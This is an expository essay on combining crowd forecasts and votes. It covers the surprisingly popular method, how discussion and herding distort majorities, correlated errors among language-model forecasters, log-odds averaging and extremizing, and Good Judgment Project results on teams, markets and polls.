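In the example with 30% misleading questions, an infinitely large crowd splits 70–30 on ordinary questions and 60–40 on misleading ones. Anybody who knew this could follow the 70% majorities, reverse the 60% ones, and be right every time. The size of the majority shows which questions are misleading, but the majority rule ignores it. In *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, Lee and Lee (2017) used nine data sets to examine whether real votes also contain this information.

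For each one, they plotted how often the majority was right against the size of the majority. They then fitted a curve that could rise quickly or slowly, level off at a ceiling below 100%, or start below 50% for narrow majorities.

| Decision | Crowd | How accuracy changed with the size of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Was a beep or light longer than a standard one? (40 decisions) | Up to 228 judgments each, from 19 people | Even narrow majorities were nearly always right |
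| Skin cancer diagnosis (108 lesions) | 40 dermatologists | Rose to nearly 100% |
| Trivia (144 questions) | Up to 33 people | Rose to nearly 100%, but majorities under about 65% were usually wrong |
| Roulette bets (76 spins) | 2 to 4 gamblers | No change; about half were right |
| Guessing symbols "sent" by telepathy on the radio (30 signals) | About 1,000 to 6,000 listeners | No clear change; nearly all majorities were narrow |
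| College basketball (28 games) | 98 people | Rose to a ceiling of 73% |
| American football (226 games) | 45 fans | Rose to a ceiling of 82% |
| Australian football (198 games) | 29 newspaper pundits | Rose to a ceiling of 78% |
| Which of two players will score more in fantasy football? (6,335 comparisons) | 6 to 129 experts | No better than chance until about 80% agreed; ceiling of 59% |

The size of a majority helps indicate whether it is right in some domains but not in others. When dermatologists were nearly unanimous, they were almost always right. Fantasy football experts also agreed almost unanimously on most comparisons, but were right about 60% of the time. On trivia, Lee and Lee suggest that a team with less than 65% agreement has probably met a trick question and should go with the minority. This advice is close to the reversal in the worked example, but it is specific to that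 set of questions and would have been bad for judging beeps.

All four data sets about future events had ceilings well below 100%, though these estimates are rough. There were only 28 basketball games, and when American football fans agreed unanimously, they were right about 70% of the time, well below the fitted 82%.

Lee and Lee interpret the ceilings as measures of how predictable each sport is. I think this goes too far, because a ceiling would look the same if the outcomes were predictable but everyone in the crowd lacked the same piece of information. The Australian pundits were also nearly unanimous much more often than their accuracy justified, possibly because they followed one another's picks. Their 78% ceiling is therefore weak evidence about how well a statistical model could do on the same games.

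### The surprisingly popular answer

Reversing narrow majorities requires a set of similar questions with known answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to detect a misleading question from that question alone. It requires also asking people how they expect others to vote.

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, illustrate the method with Prelec and colleagues' data on whether Seattle is the capital of Washington State. (The capital is Olympia.)

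1. Each person answers yes or no. Here 68% answered yes, so a majority vote gets the question wrong.
2. Each person also estimates what percentage of the others will agree. Someone who answers no and expects 10% agreement is predicting that 90% will answer yes.
3. Averaging these predictions over everybody gives the expected share of yes answers, which was 89%.
4. The chosen answer is the one that got more votes than expected. "Yes" got 68% instead of 89%, and "no" got 32% instead of 11%, so the answer is no.

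The method works here because people who thought Seattle was the capital expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while many of those who knew it was Olympia also knew that most people would get it wrong. Both groups therefore predicted a large yes vote, and the knowledgeable minority's no votes made the actual yes vote smaller than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with two possible worlds. Suppose 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would answer yes if it were not. A majority vote would answer yes in both worlds. People know these percentages but are unsure which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will answer yes. In a large crowd, the actual share will be close to one end of that range. If it is close to 60%, fewer people answered yes than predicted, so the correct answer is no. If it is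 close to 90%, more people did than predicted, so the correct answer is yes.

Prelec and colleagues prove that weighting people's votes by their stated confidence cannot always work, even with ideally rational voters. In their counterexample, the voters share background beliefs, and each receives one private clue and votes accordingly.

- For Philadelphia, the background odds are 7 to 5 in favour of yes. A voter's clue points to yes with probability 20/21 if yes is true and 2/3 if it is false.
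- For Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina, the background odds are 2 to 1 against yes. The clue points to yes with probability 2/3 if yes is true and 1/6 if it is false.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives each voter's confidence and prediction of the vote.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 67% | 67% |
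| Confidence of those answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes answers | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The first three rows are identical, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. The predictions differ because they reflect what people believe is common knowledge, which a vote counts repeatedly.

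### How much it helps, and on which questions

The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. On the 290 questions for which Prelec and colleagues also asked about confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain was largest on state capitals, at 48%, and was only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted that the vote would split fairly evenly, which left the rule few chances to overturn the majority.

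The artworks are the closest of these to a forecasting problem. Art professionals know that few pieces sell for more than $30,000, so they tend to guess low when they don't recognise a work. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each guess was reasonable on its own, but the vote counted the same base rate once per person. In effect, the surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work worth more than $30,000 from 50% to about 25%. Forecasters who all start from the same base rate for a rare event could have the same problem.

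The idea also extends to votes among classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. A classifier does not predict how the others will vote, so Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, trained an additional model for each one to estimate how many of the others would agree with it. A second version trains one model to predict directly when the majority will be wrong. Both versions did better than majority voting in the paper's experiments on real data sets. However, they require training data from similar cases, so they lack the original method's main advantage, which is that it can be used on a one-off question.

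The rule has a more basic limit for real forecasts, because nobody in the crowd knows who will win next Sunday's game in the way that some people know Olympia is the capital of Washington. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have, and that this answer may be false. They suggest asking instead which outcome is more likely on current evidence. People who want one side to win can also try to manipulate the result by predicting a low vote for it. Prelec and colleagues propose discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers.

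Lee and colleagues tested the rule on all 256 regular-season games of the 2017–2018 National Football League (American football) season. Each week they asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to pick the winners and to estimate how many others would agree. They used only the answers from people who had called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", 18 a week on average. They first reported that the rule beat every alternative, with 174 correct picks, but this result was due to a coding error, and the corrected total in their *Corrigendum* is 170.

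| Method | Games correct out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Majority of the knowledgeable participants | 172.5 |
| Majority of 94 media experts | 172.5 |
| Surprisingly popular rule | 170 |
| Elo, a statistical rating based on past results | 164.5 |

A tie counts as half a game. The differences over one season are too small to rank the methods. But the rule did not show the large gains it had made on state capitals, and it did much worse when Lee and colleagues included all the participants.

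When the Seattle Seahawks played the Philadelphia Eagles, 42% of participants picked Seattle. The group had expected 34%, so the rule chose Seattle, which won. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% picked Cleveland and the group had expected 20%. The rule chose Cleveland because of that two-point gap, which is less than one person's vote in a group of about 18, and Pittsburgh won.

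The rule can beat a majority vote on future events only if a minority has relevant information that most people lack and the voters have some idea of how the rest will vote. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question how often such minorities exist. They suggest repeating the test with media experts, who would have to estimate, without seeing their colleagues' picks, how many agreed with them.

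## What discussion and shared advisers do to a vote

Forecasters talk to each other, read each other's forecasts and may consult the same language models. Whether this makes the crowd less accurate depends on who influences whom, and on whether the crowd's answer is a number or a vote. In 2004 the journalist James Surowiecki popularised a stricter view, that a crowd is accurate only if its members form their opinions separately.

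### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders it recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for close estimates. After each round, they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, all 12 estimates for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two.

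When students could see others' answers, their estimates became much more alike, but the group's error barely changed. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so it took about one more estimate on each side to bracket it. The students still became more confident than when they worked alone.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They recruited 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Everyone first answered alone. Most then revised their answers twice, each time after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to, while control groups revised theirs without seeing anyone else's. Everyone in the decentralised networks had four connections,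 while in the centralised ones one person was connected to the other 39, who saw only that person's answer.

These are the results for the 13 decentralised networks, in standard deviations of the first answers:

| | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the estimates | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The mean guess became more accurate in 12 of the 13 networks and hardly changed in the control groups. It improved because the people furthest from the true value revised their guesses the most, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 100 and 160, so their mean is 130. If each moves halfway towards the other, the mean stays at 130. If the first moves a fifth of the way, to 112, and the second moves three-fifths, to 124, the mean falls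 to 118.

In the centralised networks, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away. Choosing a good person for the middle would have been difficult, because people's accuracy on one question barely predicted their accuracy on the next.

### Why both results can hold

A narrower spread of estimates does not by itself make a crowd worse, though Lorenz and colleagues treated the loss of diversity as damage. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance of the estimates falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Becker (2018), in a dissertation with the same title as the network paper, notes that Simon Farrell confirmed this with Lorenz and colleagues' data.

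The two teams also measured the group's error differently. A few of the Zurich students' guesses were enormous, so their mean first guess for the number of murders was 838, against a true figure of 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less influence and came to 174. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) reanalysed the data using the mean and found that it became more accurate in 72% of trials. Becker's dissertation adds that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect gains of the size found in the larger one.

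The effect of interaction also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting if their first estimates had a long tail of very high values. A few absurd guesses then dominate the simple mean, and giving extra weight to one randomly chosen person usually helps, because that person is unlikely to have made one of those guesses. When the first estimates had no such tail, groups did better if influence was spread evenly. Probabilities are closer to this second case, because they cannot exceed 1.

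### How discussion enlarges a wrong majority

The benefits of discussion are much less reliable for yes-or-no answers. The 2021 paper by Becker, Guilbeault and Smith describes how, on these questions, the initial majority tends to grow when people exchange opinions, whether or not it is right.

If people see only each other's votes, those in the minority are more likely to switch than those in the majority, and this can outweigh any tendency of people who are right to be more stubborn. Suppose 12 of 20 people are wrong. In the minority, 30% of people switch if they are right and 40% if they are wrong. In the majority, 5% switch if they are right and 10% if they are wrong. People who are right are more stubborn in both positions, but on average 2.4 of the 8 who are right join the majority, and only 1.2 of the 12 who are wrong leave it.

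Becker and colleagues tested this in 60 trials, each with 20 people answering one question. A typical question was whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Participants voted, saw everyone's votes and could then revise their own.

| First vote | Groups | Average change in the share who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 33 | +9.3 percentage points |
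| Majority wrong | 26 | −6.3 percentage points |

The remaining group split evenly. Among the groups whose vote changed, every one that started with a correct majority improved, and 81% of those that started with a wrong majority got worse. Some of the exceptions came from a question about Coca-Cola's market value, which participants may have had time to look up.

Seeing the votes raised the share of people who were right by about 2.4 points, averaged over the 59 groups. When a wrong majority grows, the majority vote is no less accurate, because it was already wrong, but the size of the majority becomes misleading. In one trial, a wrong majority grew from 53% to 74%. If the share of votes for each answer is used as its probability, the Brier score for that question worsens from 0.28 to 0.55.

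### When the estimate improves and the vote gets worse

Having people discuss numbers before they vote, an obvious remedy, can still enlarge a wrong majority even while it improves the group's estimate. Suppose five people forecast how many seats a party will win, and the yes-or-no question is whether it will win at least 100. The party goes on to win 120.

| | Estimates | Mean | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
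| Before discussion | 50, 70, 80, 105, 145 | 90 | 3–2 for no |
| After discussion | 70, 80, 85, 95, 140 | 94 | 4–1 for no |

All five moved towards the group's original mean of 90. The three lowest forecasters improved, and because the highest one barely moved, the mean rose towards 120. Every revision affects the mean, but a vote changes only when a forecast crosses the threshold of 100. The three who improved stayed below it, so the only vote that changed was that of the person who went from 105 to 95.

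Becker and colleagues show that if discussion continues until everyone agrees, the initial majority grows unless the threshold lies between the group's initial median and the number it agrees on. Galton's ox would be an exception if the threshold were 1,200 lb, which lies between the median guess and the mean, and the visitors had talked until they all accepted the mean. They would then have voted unanimously for the right answer.

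The same argument applies to probabilities, with 0.5 as the threshold for a yes vote. If five forecasters start at 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and all settle on their mean of 0.56, a 3–2 vote for yes becomes 5–0. The vote now looks conclusive, although the average forecast has not changed and everyone considers the question close to a coin flip.

To see how often this happens, Becker and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which people had exchanged numerical estimates, including the Zurich experiment and the one with networks of 40. For each trial, they worked out how people would have voted on 99 thresholds before and after the exchange. Their rule correctly predicted whether the majority would grow or shrink in 76% to 84% of cases, depending on the experiment. Only 21% of people's answers fell between their group's first median and final mean, so a threshold picked at random from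 the answers would usually favour the initial majority.

People in one of the networks estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Before they saw one another's answers, 74% guessed below 600, and the mean estimate was 435. Afterwards the mean improved to 466, but the share guessing below 600 rose to 84%.

Nobody in these three experiments voted, so the results assume that people would have voted in line with their estimates. In two of the experiments, participants saw only numbers, so they had little chance to persuade anyone. In the third, they could chat and state their confidence, and the pattern was much the same. A minority with a convincing argument could still win over a majority, but Becker and colleagues expect this to be rare and cite an analysis of jury deliberations in which the initial majority usually prevailed.

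They advise discussing the estimate and then averaging the answers or, if a vote is unavoidable, collecting the votes before people learn what others think. They know of no way to tell beforehand whether discussion will make a particular vote more accurate.

### Looking before forecasting

In the laboratory experiments, everyone gave an independent answer first. On a public forecasting site, people may see the crowd's forecast before making their own, in which case there is no record of what they would have said without it.

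In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2015) tracked which pages users of Estimize, a website for forecasting company earnings, viewed before making their forecasts. Users who had seen more public information gave less weight to what they knew privately. Da and Huang found that this made individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate.

Seeing someone else's forecast can improve a person's own forecast but make the consensus worse. Suppose two people have private estimates with independent errors, each with an expected squared error of 1. If they forecast separately, the mean of their forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.5. Now suppose the second person sees the first forecast and submits the average of it and their own estimate. The error of the second forecast falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error of the consensus rises from 0.5 to 0.625 because the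 first person's estimate now makes up three-quarters of it. With more forecasters, the early ones also have a disproportionate influence. WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), a university news article about the study, notes that herding mattered most when influential users forecast early.

Users who choose to look at other forecasts may differ from those who do not, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize that restricted what users could see for randomly selected stocks. According to WashU, the Estimize consensus was more accurate than Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates, and 64% of the time when they could not. In autumn 2015, Estimize began hiding other users' estimates from people until they had posted their own.

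The design of a forecasting site can change any crowd baseline taken from it. A program that was more accurate than Wall Street 60% of the time would look better than the Estimize crowd on one version of the site and worse on the other, even though both versions draw on the same kind of users.

### When forecasters ask the same model

A language model that many forecasters consult could influence them much as the person at the centre of a network does. If it is more accurate than they are, their individual forecasts should improve, but they will also share its mistakes. Asking several models would help only if the models make different mistakes.

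*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well behind the best models, on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each model gave a probability based on the question's title and background. Spiro measured the error of each forecast as the probability minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

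The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it looks, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the questions resolve yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, even though the forecasters share no information or biases. The human figures come from an earlier study, so they don't show how correlated people's errors would be on these 568 questions. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

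### Has the models' bias reached human forecasts?

To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 1 with the first one after February 1, 2023. The community's forecasts tended to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20.

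But people and models might both have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro also controlled for the direction of the actual outcome. The remaining association with the models' forecasts was small and not statistically significant. For every 10 points that the models' forecast was above the community's, the community's forecast rose by an estimated 0.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

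This is evidence against a large effect on Metaculus in the first months of ChatGPT, but we can infer little from it about later years. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Forecasters in early 2023 also could not have consulted the three models, which are newer, and ChatGPT's answers at the time may have been different. Metaculus forecasters are unusually experienced, and the site's median would hardly move if only a few of them copied a chatbot.

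Spiro's final test compared errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, the community and the models overestimated the chance of yes on largely the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. But shared outcomes are a problem here too, because if an unusually large share of technology questions happened to resolve no, both people and models would appear too optimistic about technology. The change in the correlation could also easily be due to chance, since there were only 16 technology questions in the earlier period and 8 in the later one.

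### A human baseline that includes the machine

Spiro's results do not establish how much language models influence human crowds today. If forecasters rely on these models, comparing a crowd with a model no longer measures how well people forecast without one.

Suppose people on their own would give an event a probability *h*, a model's forecast is *m*, and the crowd gives that forecast a weight *w*. The crowd's forecast is then (1 − *w*)*h* + *wm*, and the gap between the crowd and the model is (1 − *w*) times the gap between *h* and *m*. With a weight of one quarter, the gap is a quarter smaller than it would be if people had forecast on their own. A near tie could therefore mean that the crowd copied the model, not that people and the model are equally good.

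The crowd can also beat the model because it used the model's forecasts. Suppose people on their own would have been as accurate as the model overall, with the two closer to the truth on different questions. If the crowd averages its own forecasts with the model's, the result can score better than either. The crowd then appears to be the better forecaster, although people alone would only have tied.

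Estimize could solve its problem by hiding users' forecasts from one another, but a forecasting site cannot stop its users from consulting a chatbot in another window. It would help to ask forecasters whether they used one and to record their forecasts beforehand. Spiro recommends a randomised experiment that gives only some forecasters access to AI, which would measure the influence directly.

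## How the choice of aggregation rule changes the crowd baseline

A panel votes no whether all its members give an event a probability of 0.45 or all give it 0.05. Suppose one well-calibrated panel gives 0.45 for each of 100 events, and another gives 0.05 for each of 100 others. About 45 of the first panel's events will happen and about 5 of the second's, but both panels vote no every time.

If a calibrated crowd puts the probability at *p* and a majority vote for "no" replaces that forecast with 0, the expected Brier score rises by *p*². It rises from 0.2475 to 0.45 for the panel at 0.45, but only from 0.0475 to 0.05 for the panel at 0.05. Judged by the Brier score alone, voting therefore does the most harm on close questions and almost none on rare events.

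A majority vote gives too little information for many decisions about rare events. Suppose a city can spend $10,000 on sandbags to prevent $200,000 of flood damage. The sandbags are worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 5%, so the city should buy them if forecasters put the chance at 20% but not if they put it at 1%. The majority would vote no in both cases. An insurer setting a premium also needs the probability, since the right premium rises with it.

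A vote is adequate when people only need to know which answer is more likely and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. It is also a fair comparison for a model that only answers yes or no. The city could use a vote if it instead asked each forecaster whether the chance of a flood is above 5%.

### Means, medians and log-odds

The mean and the median keep the probabilities. So does a third kind of average, which uses log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *f* are *f*/(1 − *f*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

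L(*f*) = ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)]

This method averages the forecasts' log-odds and converts the result, *L*, back to a probability with *f* = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Douven notes that for yes-or-no questions this is the same as taking the geometric means of the yes probabilities and of the no probabilities, then rescaling the two means so that they add up to 1.

| Forecasts | Vote | Median | Mean | Log-odds average |
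|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | No | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The rules nearly agree on the first panel, but on the second the mean is almost seven times the median. The person who said 0.9 may be a crank or may know something the others don't. The mean gives that forecast a lot of influence, while the median would be the same if the person had said 0.04. The five forecasts don't contain enough information to determine which treatment is better.

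The log-odds average is more sensitive than the mean to differences between small probabilities. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 0.33 to 0.5, so the two changes affect the log-odds average about equally. But a single forecast of exactly 0 makes the pooled forecast 0 whatever the other forecasts are, so people who use this rule have to cap extreme forecasts.

If all the forecasts are on the same side of 0.5, the log-odds average is at least as far from 0.5 as the mean. The logarithmic score of the log-odds average is also never worse than the forecasters' average score, because the method takes the geometric means of the yes and no probabilities and divides each by their sum, which cannot exceed 1.

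### Extremizing

None of these averages can be more confident than the most confident forecaster, even when the combined evidence justifies more confidence. Suppose an event starts with a probability of 0.5, and three forecasters with separate evidence each say 0.7. Because the starting odds were even, odds of 7 to 3 mean that each forecaster's evidence is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. If the three pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the ratios multiply under Bayes' rule, and the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.93.

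If all three had read the same report, they would share only one piece of evidence and the answer would stay at 0.7. The mean, the median and the log-odds average are 0.7 in both cases.

Extremizing adjusts for this by moving the average forecast *m* away from 0.5:

extremized forecast = *m*ᵃ / [*m*ᵃ + (1 − *m*)ᵃ]

This multiplies the log-odds by *a*. Setting *a* = 1 changes nothing, which is right when forecasters share all their evidence, and *a* = 3 gives 0.93 in the example. Real crowds usually share some of their evidence, so the best value tends to be in between. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) used past seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament to estimate it at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecaster teams. These values would turn 0.7 into 0.78 and 0.75, respectively.

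Extremizing can also help when everyone has the same evidence, because the probability scale compresses forecasts, a point that *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) credits to Baron and colleagues. Someone who should say 0.98 can be too high by at most 0.02 but too low by much more, so the average of many noisy forecasts ends up too close to 0.5.

Peng and colleagues combine forecasts from language models using a formula that covers both averaging and extremizing. They multiply each forecaster's log-odds by a weight learned from past questions and add up the results, without requiring the weights to sum to 1. In the example, weights of 1/3 give 0.7 and weights of 1 give 0.93.

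For rare events, moving away from 0.5 can be a move in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 and three forecasters with separate evidence each say 0.2. All of them have found reasons to think the event more likely than usual. Each has multiplied the odds by 9/4, from 1/9 to 1/4, so the combined odds are (1/9) × (9/4)³ = 81/64, a probability of 0.56. Extremizing with *a* = 3 would instead lower 0.2 to 0.015. The correct calculation adds up each person's shift from the base rate *b*:

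combined log-odds = L(*b*) + Σ [L(*fᵢ*) − L(*b*)]

When *b* = 0.5, L(*b*) is zero and this becomes the simple sum, so the usual formula is safest on question sets where about half resolve yes.

### The Good Judgment Project

Most of the evidence on how much these choices matter comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team based at the University of Pennsylvania. It competed against four other university groups in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012.

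The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to probability training and to working alone, working alone but seeing how others' forecasts were distributed, or discussing the questions in online teams. The training took about 45 minutes and covered base rates, averaging several estimates and common errors such as overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

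These are individual Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. The project used Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, so on yes-or-no questions the scores are twice what they would be on the 0-to-1 scale common today.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.39 | |
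| Saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.34 | |
| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters | | 0.19 |

Training alone lowered the score by 8% to 10%, teamwork alone by about 18%, and the two together by 25% to 28%. Forecasters chose their own questions, which could distort these raw averages, but training and teamwork also helped when Mellers and colleagues compared people on the same questions.

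The table doesn't show how much training or teamwork improves a crowd forecast. Teammates who share news will probably agree more, which leaves less for averaging to correct, so teamwork may improve the crowd's forecast less than it improves the members' own forecasts.

The superforecasters' score was 32% lower than that of trained ordinary teams, but this comparison was not randomised. The superforecasters were talented, worked with other talented people, and tried much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in regular teams. Some of the gap probably came from their more recent forecasts. Luck alone can't explain their lead, because if the top 2% had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that this did not happen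 in either of two consecutive years.

### Prediction markets against polls of forecasters

The project also compared markets with prediction polls, in which forecasters state probabilities directly and these are then combined statistically. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or a poll and compared the results on 261 events. In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts.

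Team polls beat the market only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls won mostly because they did better in the early stages of long-running questions. The experiment left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

Markets also differ among themselves. In the 2017 experiment traders could only buy from and sell to one another, so the price could go stale when few people were trading. The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. It sets the price of a yes share, as a fraction of the payout, at

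e^(*y*/*b*) / [e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)],

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of yes and no shares it has sold and *b* controls how slowly the price moves. The project set *b* to 250, so the first person to buy 100 yes shares moved the price from 0.50 to 0.60.

Atanasov and colleagues compared the two market designs in a randomised experiment with over 1,300 traders and 147 questions. The automated market's Brier score was 14% lower. Its advantage seemed largest on questions with few traders, although this analysis was exploratory. The type of market used may therefore partly explain why the polls did better in 2017.

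Even a good market price leaves out some of what its traders know. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* that combining prices with people's stated probabilities was significantly more accurate than using prices alone.

Differences between aggregation rules can also be mistaken for differences between forecasters. Penn Today repeats a well-known claim that the superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%. A review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, attributes part of this gap to the way the forecasts were combined. The analysts' forecast was the price in an internal market that apparently had little trading, while the superforecasters' project combined forecasts with its best algorithm. When the review compared the analysts' market with a market of the project's forecasters,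 the two did about equally well.

### Small selected crowds

One can also drop most of the crowd instead of weighting everybody. In *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick recommend ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the top five. They found this accurate in a wide range of settings, using simulations and 90 existing data sets. Following only the best person is riskier, but Soll (2013) notes that it can work well when skill varies widely and the person chosen is one of the better judges.

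Five people can be enough because correlated errors limit how much adding more people helps. If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, averaging five people reduces the expected squared error to 44% of one person's, and averaging fifty reduces it to 31%. The average of five people would be as accurate as the average of all fifty if each of the five had an expected squared error 29% smaller than the typical member's.

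Smaller, selected crowds have beaten larger ones on real forecasts. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, a news article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an analysis of a long-running survey of US economists. The average forecast of the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters was more accurate than the average of all the forecasts, and including more than ten made it worse. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* found that smaller crowds chosen in advance also beat the larger crowd in fantasy soccer, which has millions of participants.

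Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed choosing people by their contribution, meaning how much worse the crowd's average score would have been without them. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 to an event that happens. Their mean of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. Removing the first person raises the error to 0.16, so that person contributed 0.07. Removing either of the others lowers it to 0.0625, so each of them made the crowd slightly worse.

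They tested the idea on 104 yes-or-no questions, using 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten. For each question, they calculated the weights from all the others. Their scores out of 100 convert to these Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 420 | 0.163 |
| Mean of those with positive contributions (about 220) | 0.135 |
| The same people, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
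| All 420, weighted by past score | 0.227 |

Weighting forecasters by their past scores made the crowd's forecasts much worse. Budescu and Chen argue that forecasters tend to do well or badly together, so absolute scores are a poor measure of who knows more than the rest. The volunteers also chose their own questions, so someone who picked easy ones could get a good score without much skill. The Good Judgment Project based its weights on scores standardised against those of other forecasters, which may be why the weights helped.

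A fairer test used 90 later questions, with weights based only on questions that had already resolved. Contribution weighting improved the Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121 and beat the plain mean on 71 of the 90. But it worsened the score on the 16 questions about the economy, from 0.163 to 0.214.

### When a past record is too noisy

A good record is often partly luck. Suppose one forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The worse forecaster will be ahead about 31% of the time after 25 questions and about 16% after 100.

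One surprising event can also reverse the usual ranking of forecasting groups. In 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams had considered such an event unlikely. They scored 1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

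Atanasov and colleagues found that the rankings of the project's ordinary forecasters in one season correlated with their rankings in the next at 0.38 for poll scores and 0.20 for market earnings, which can depend heavily on one large bet. With these correlations, someone at the 90th percentile in one season would on average be at about the 65th in the next if ranked by poll scores, and the 58th if ranked by earnings. This much consistency is enough to improve a crowd by selecting several people, but it is a poor basis for relying on one person.

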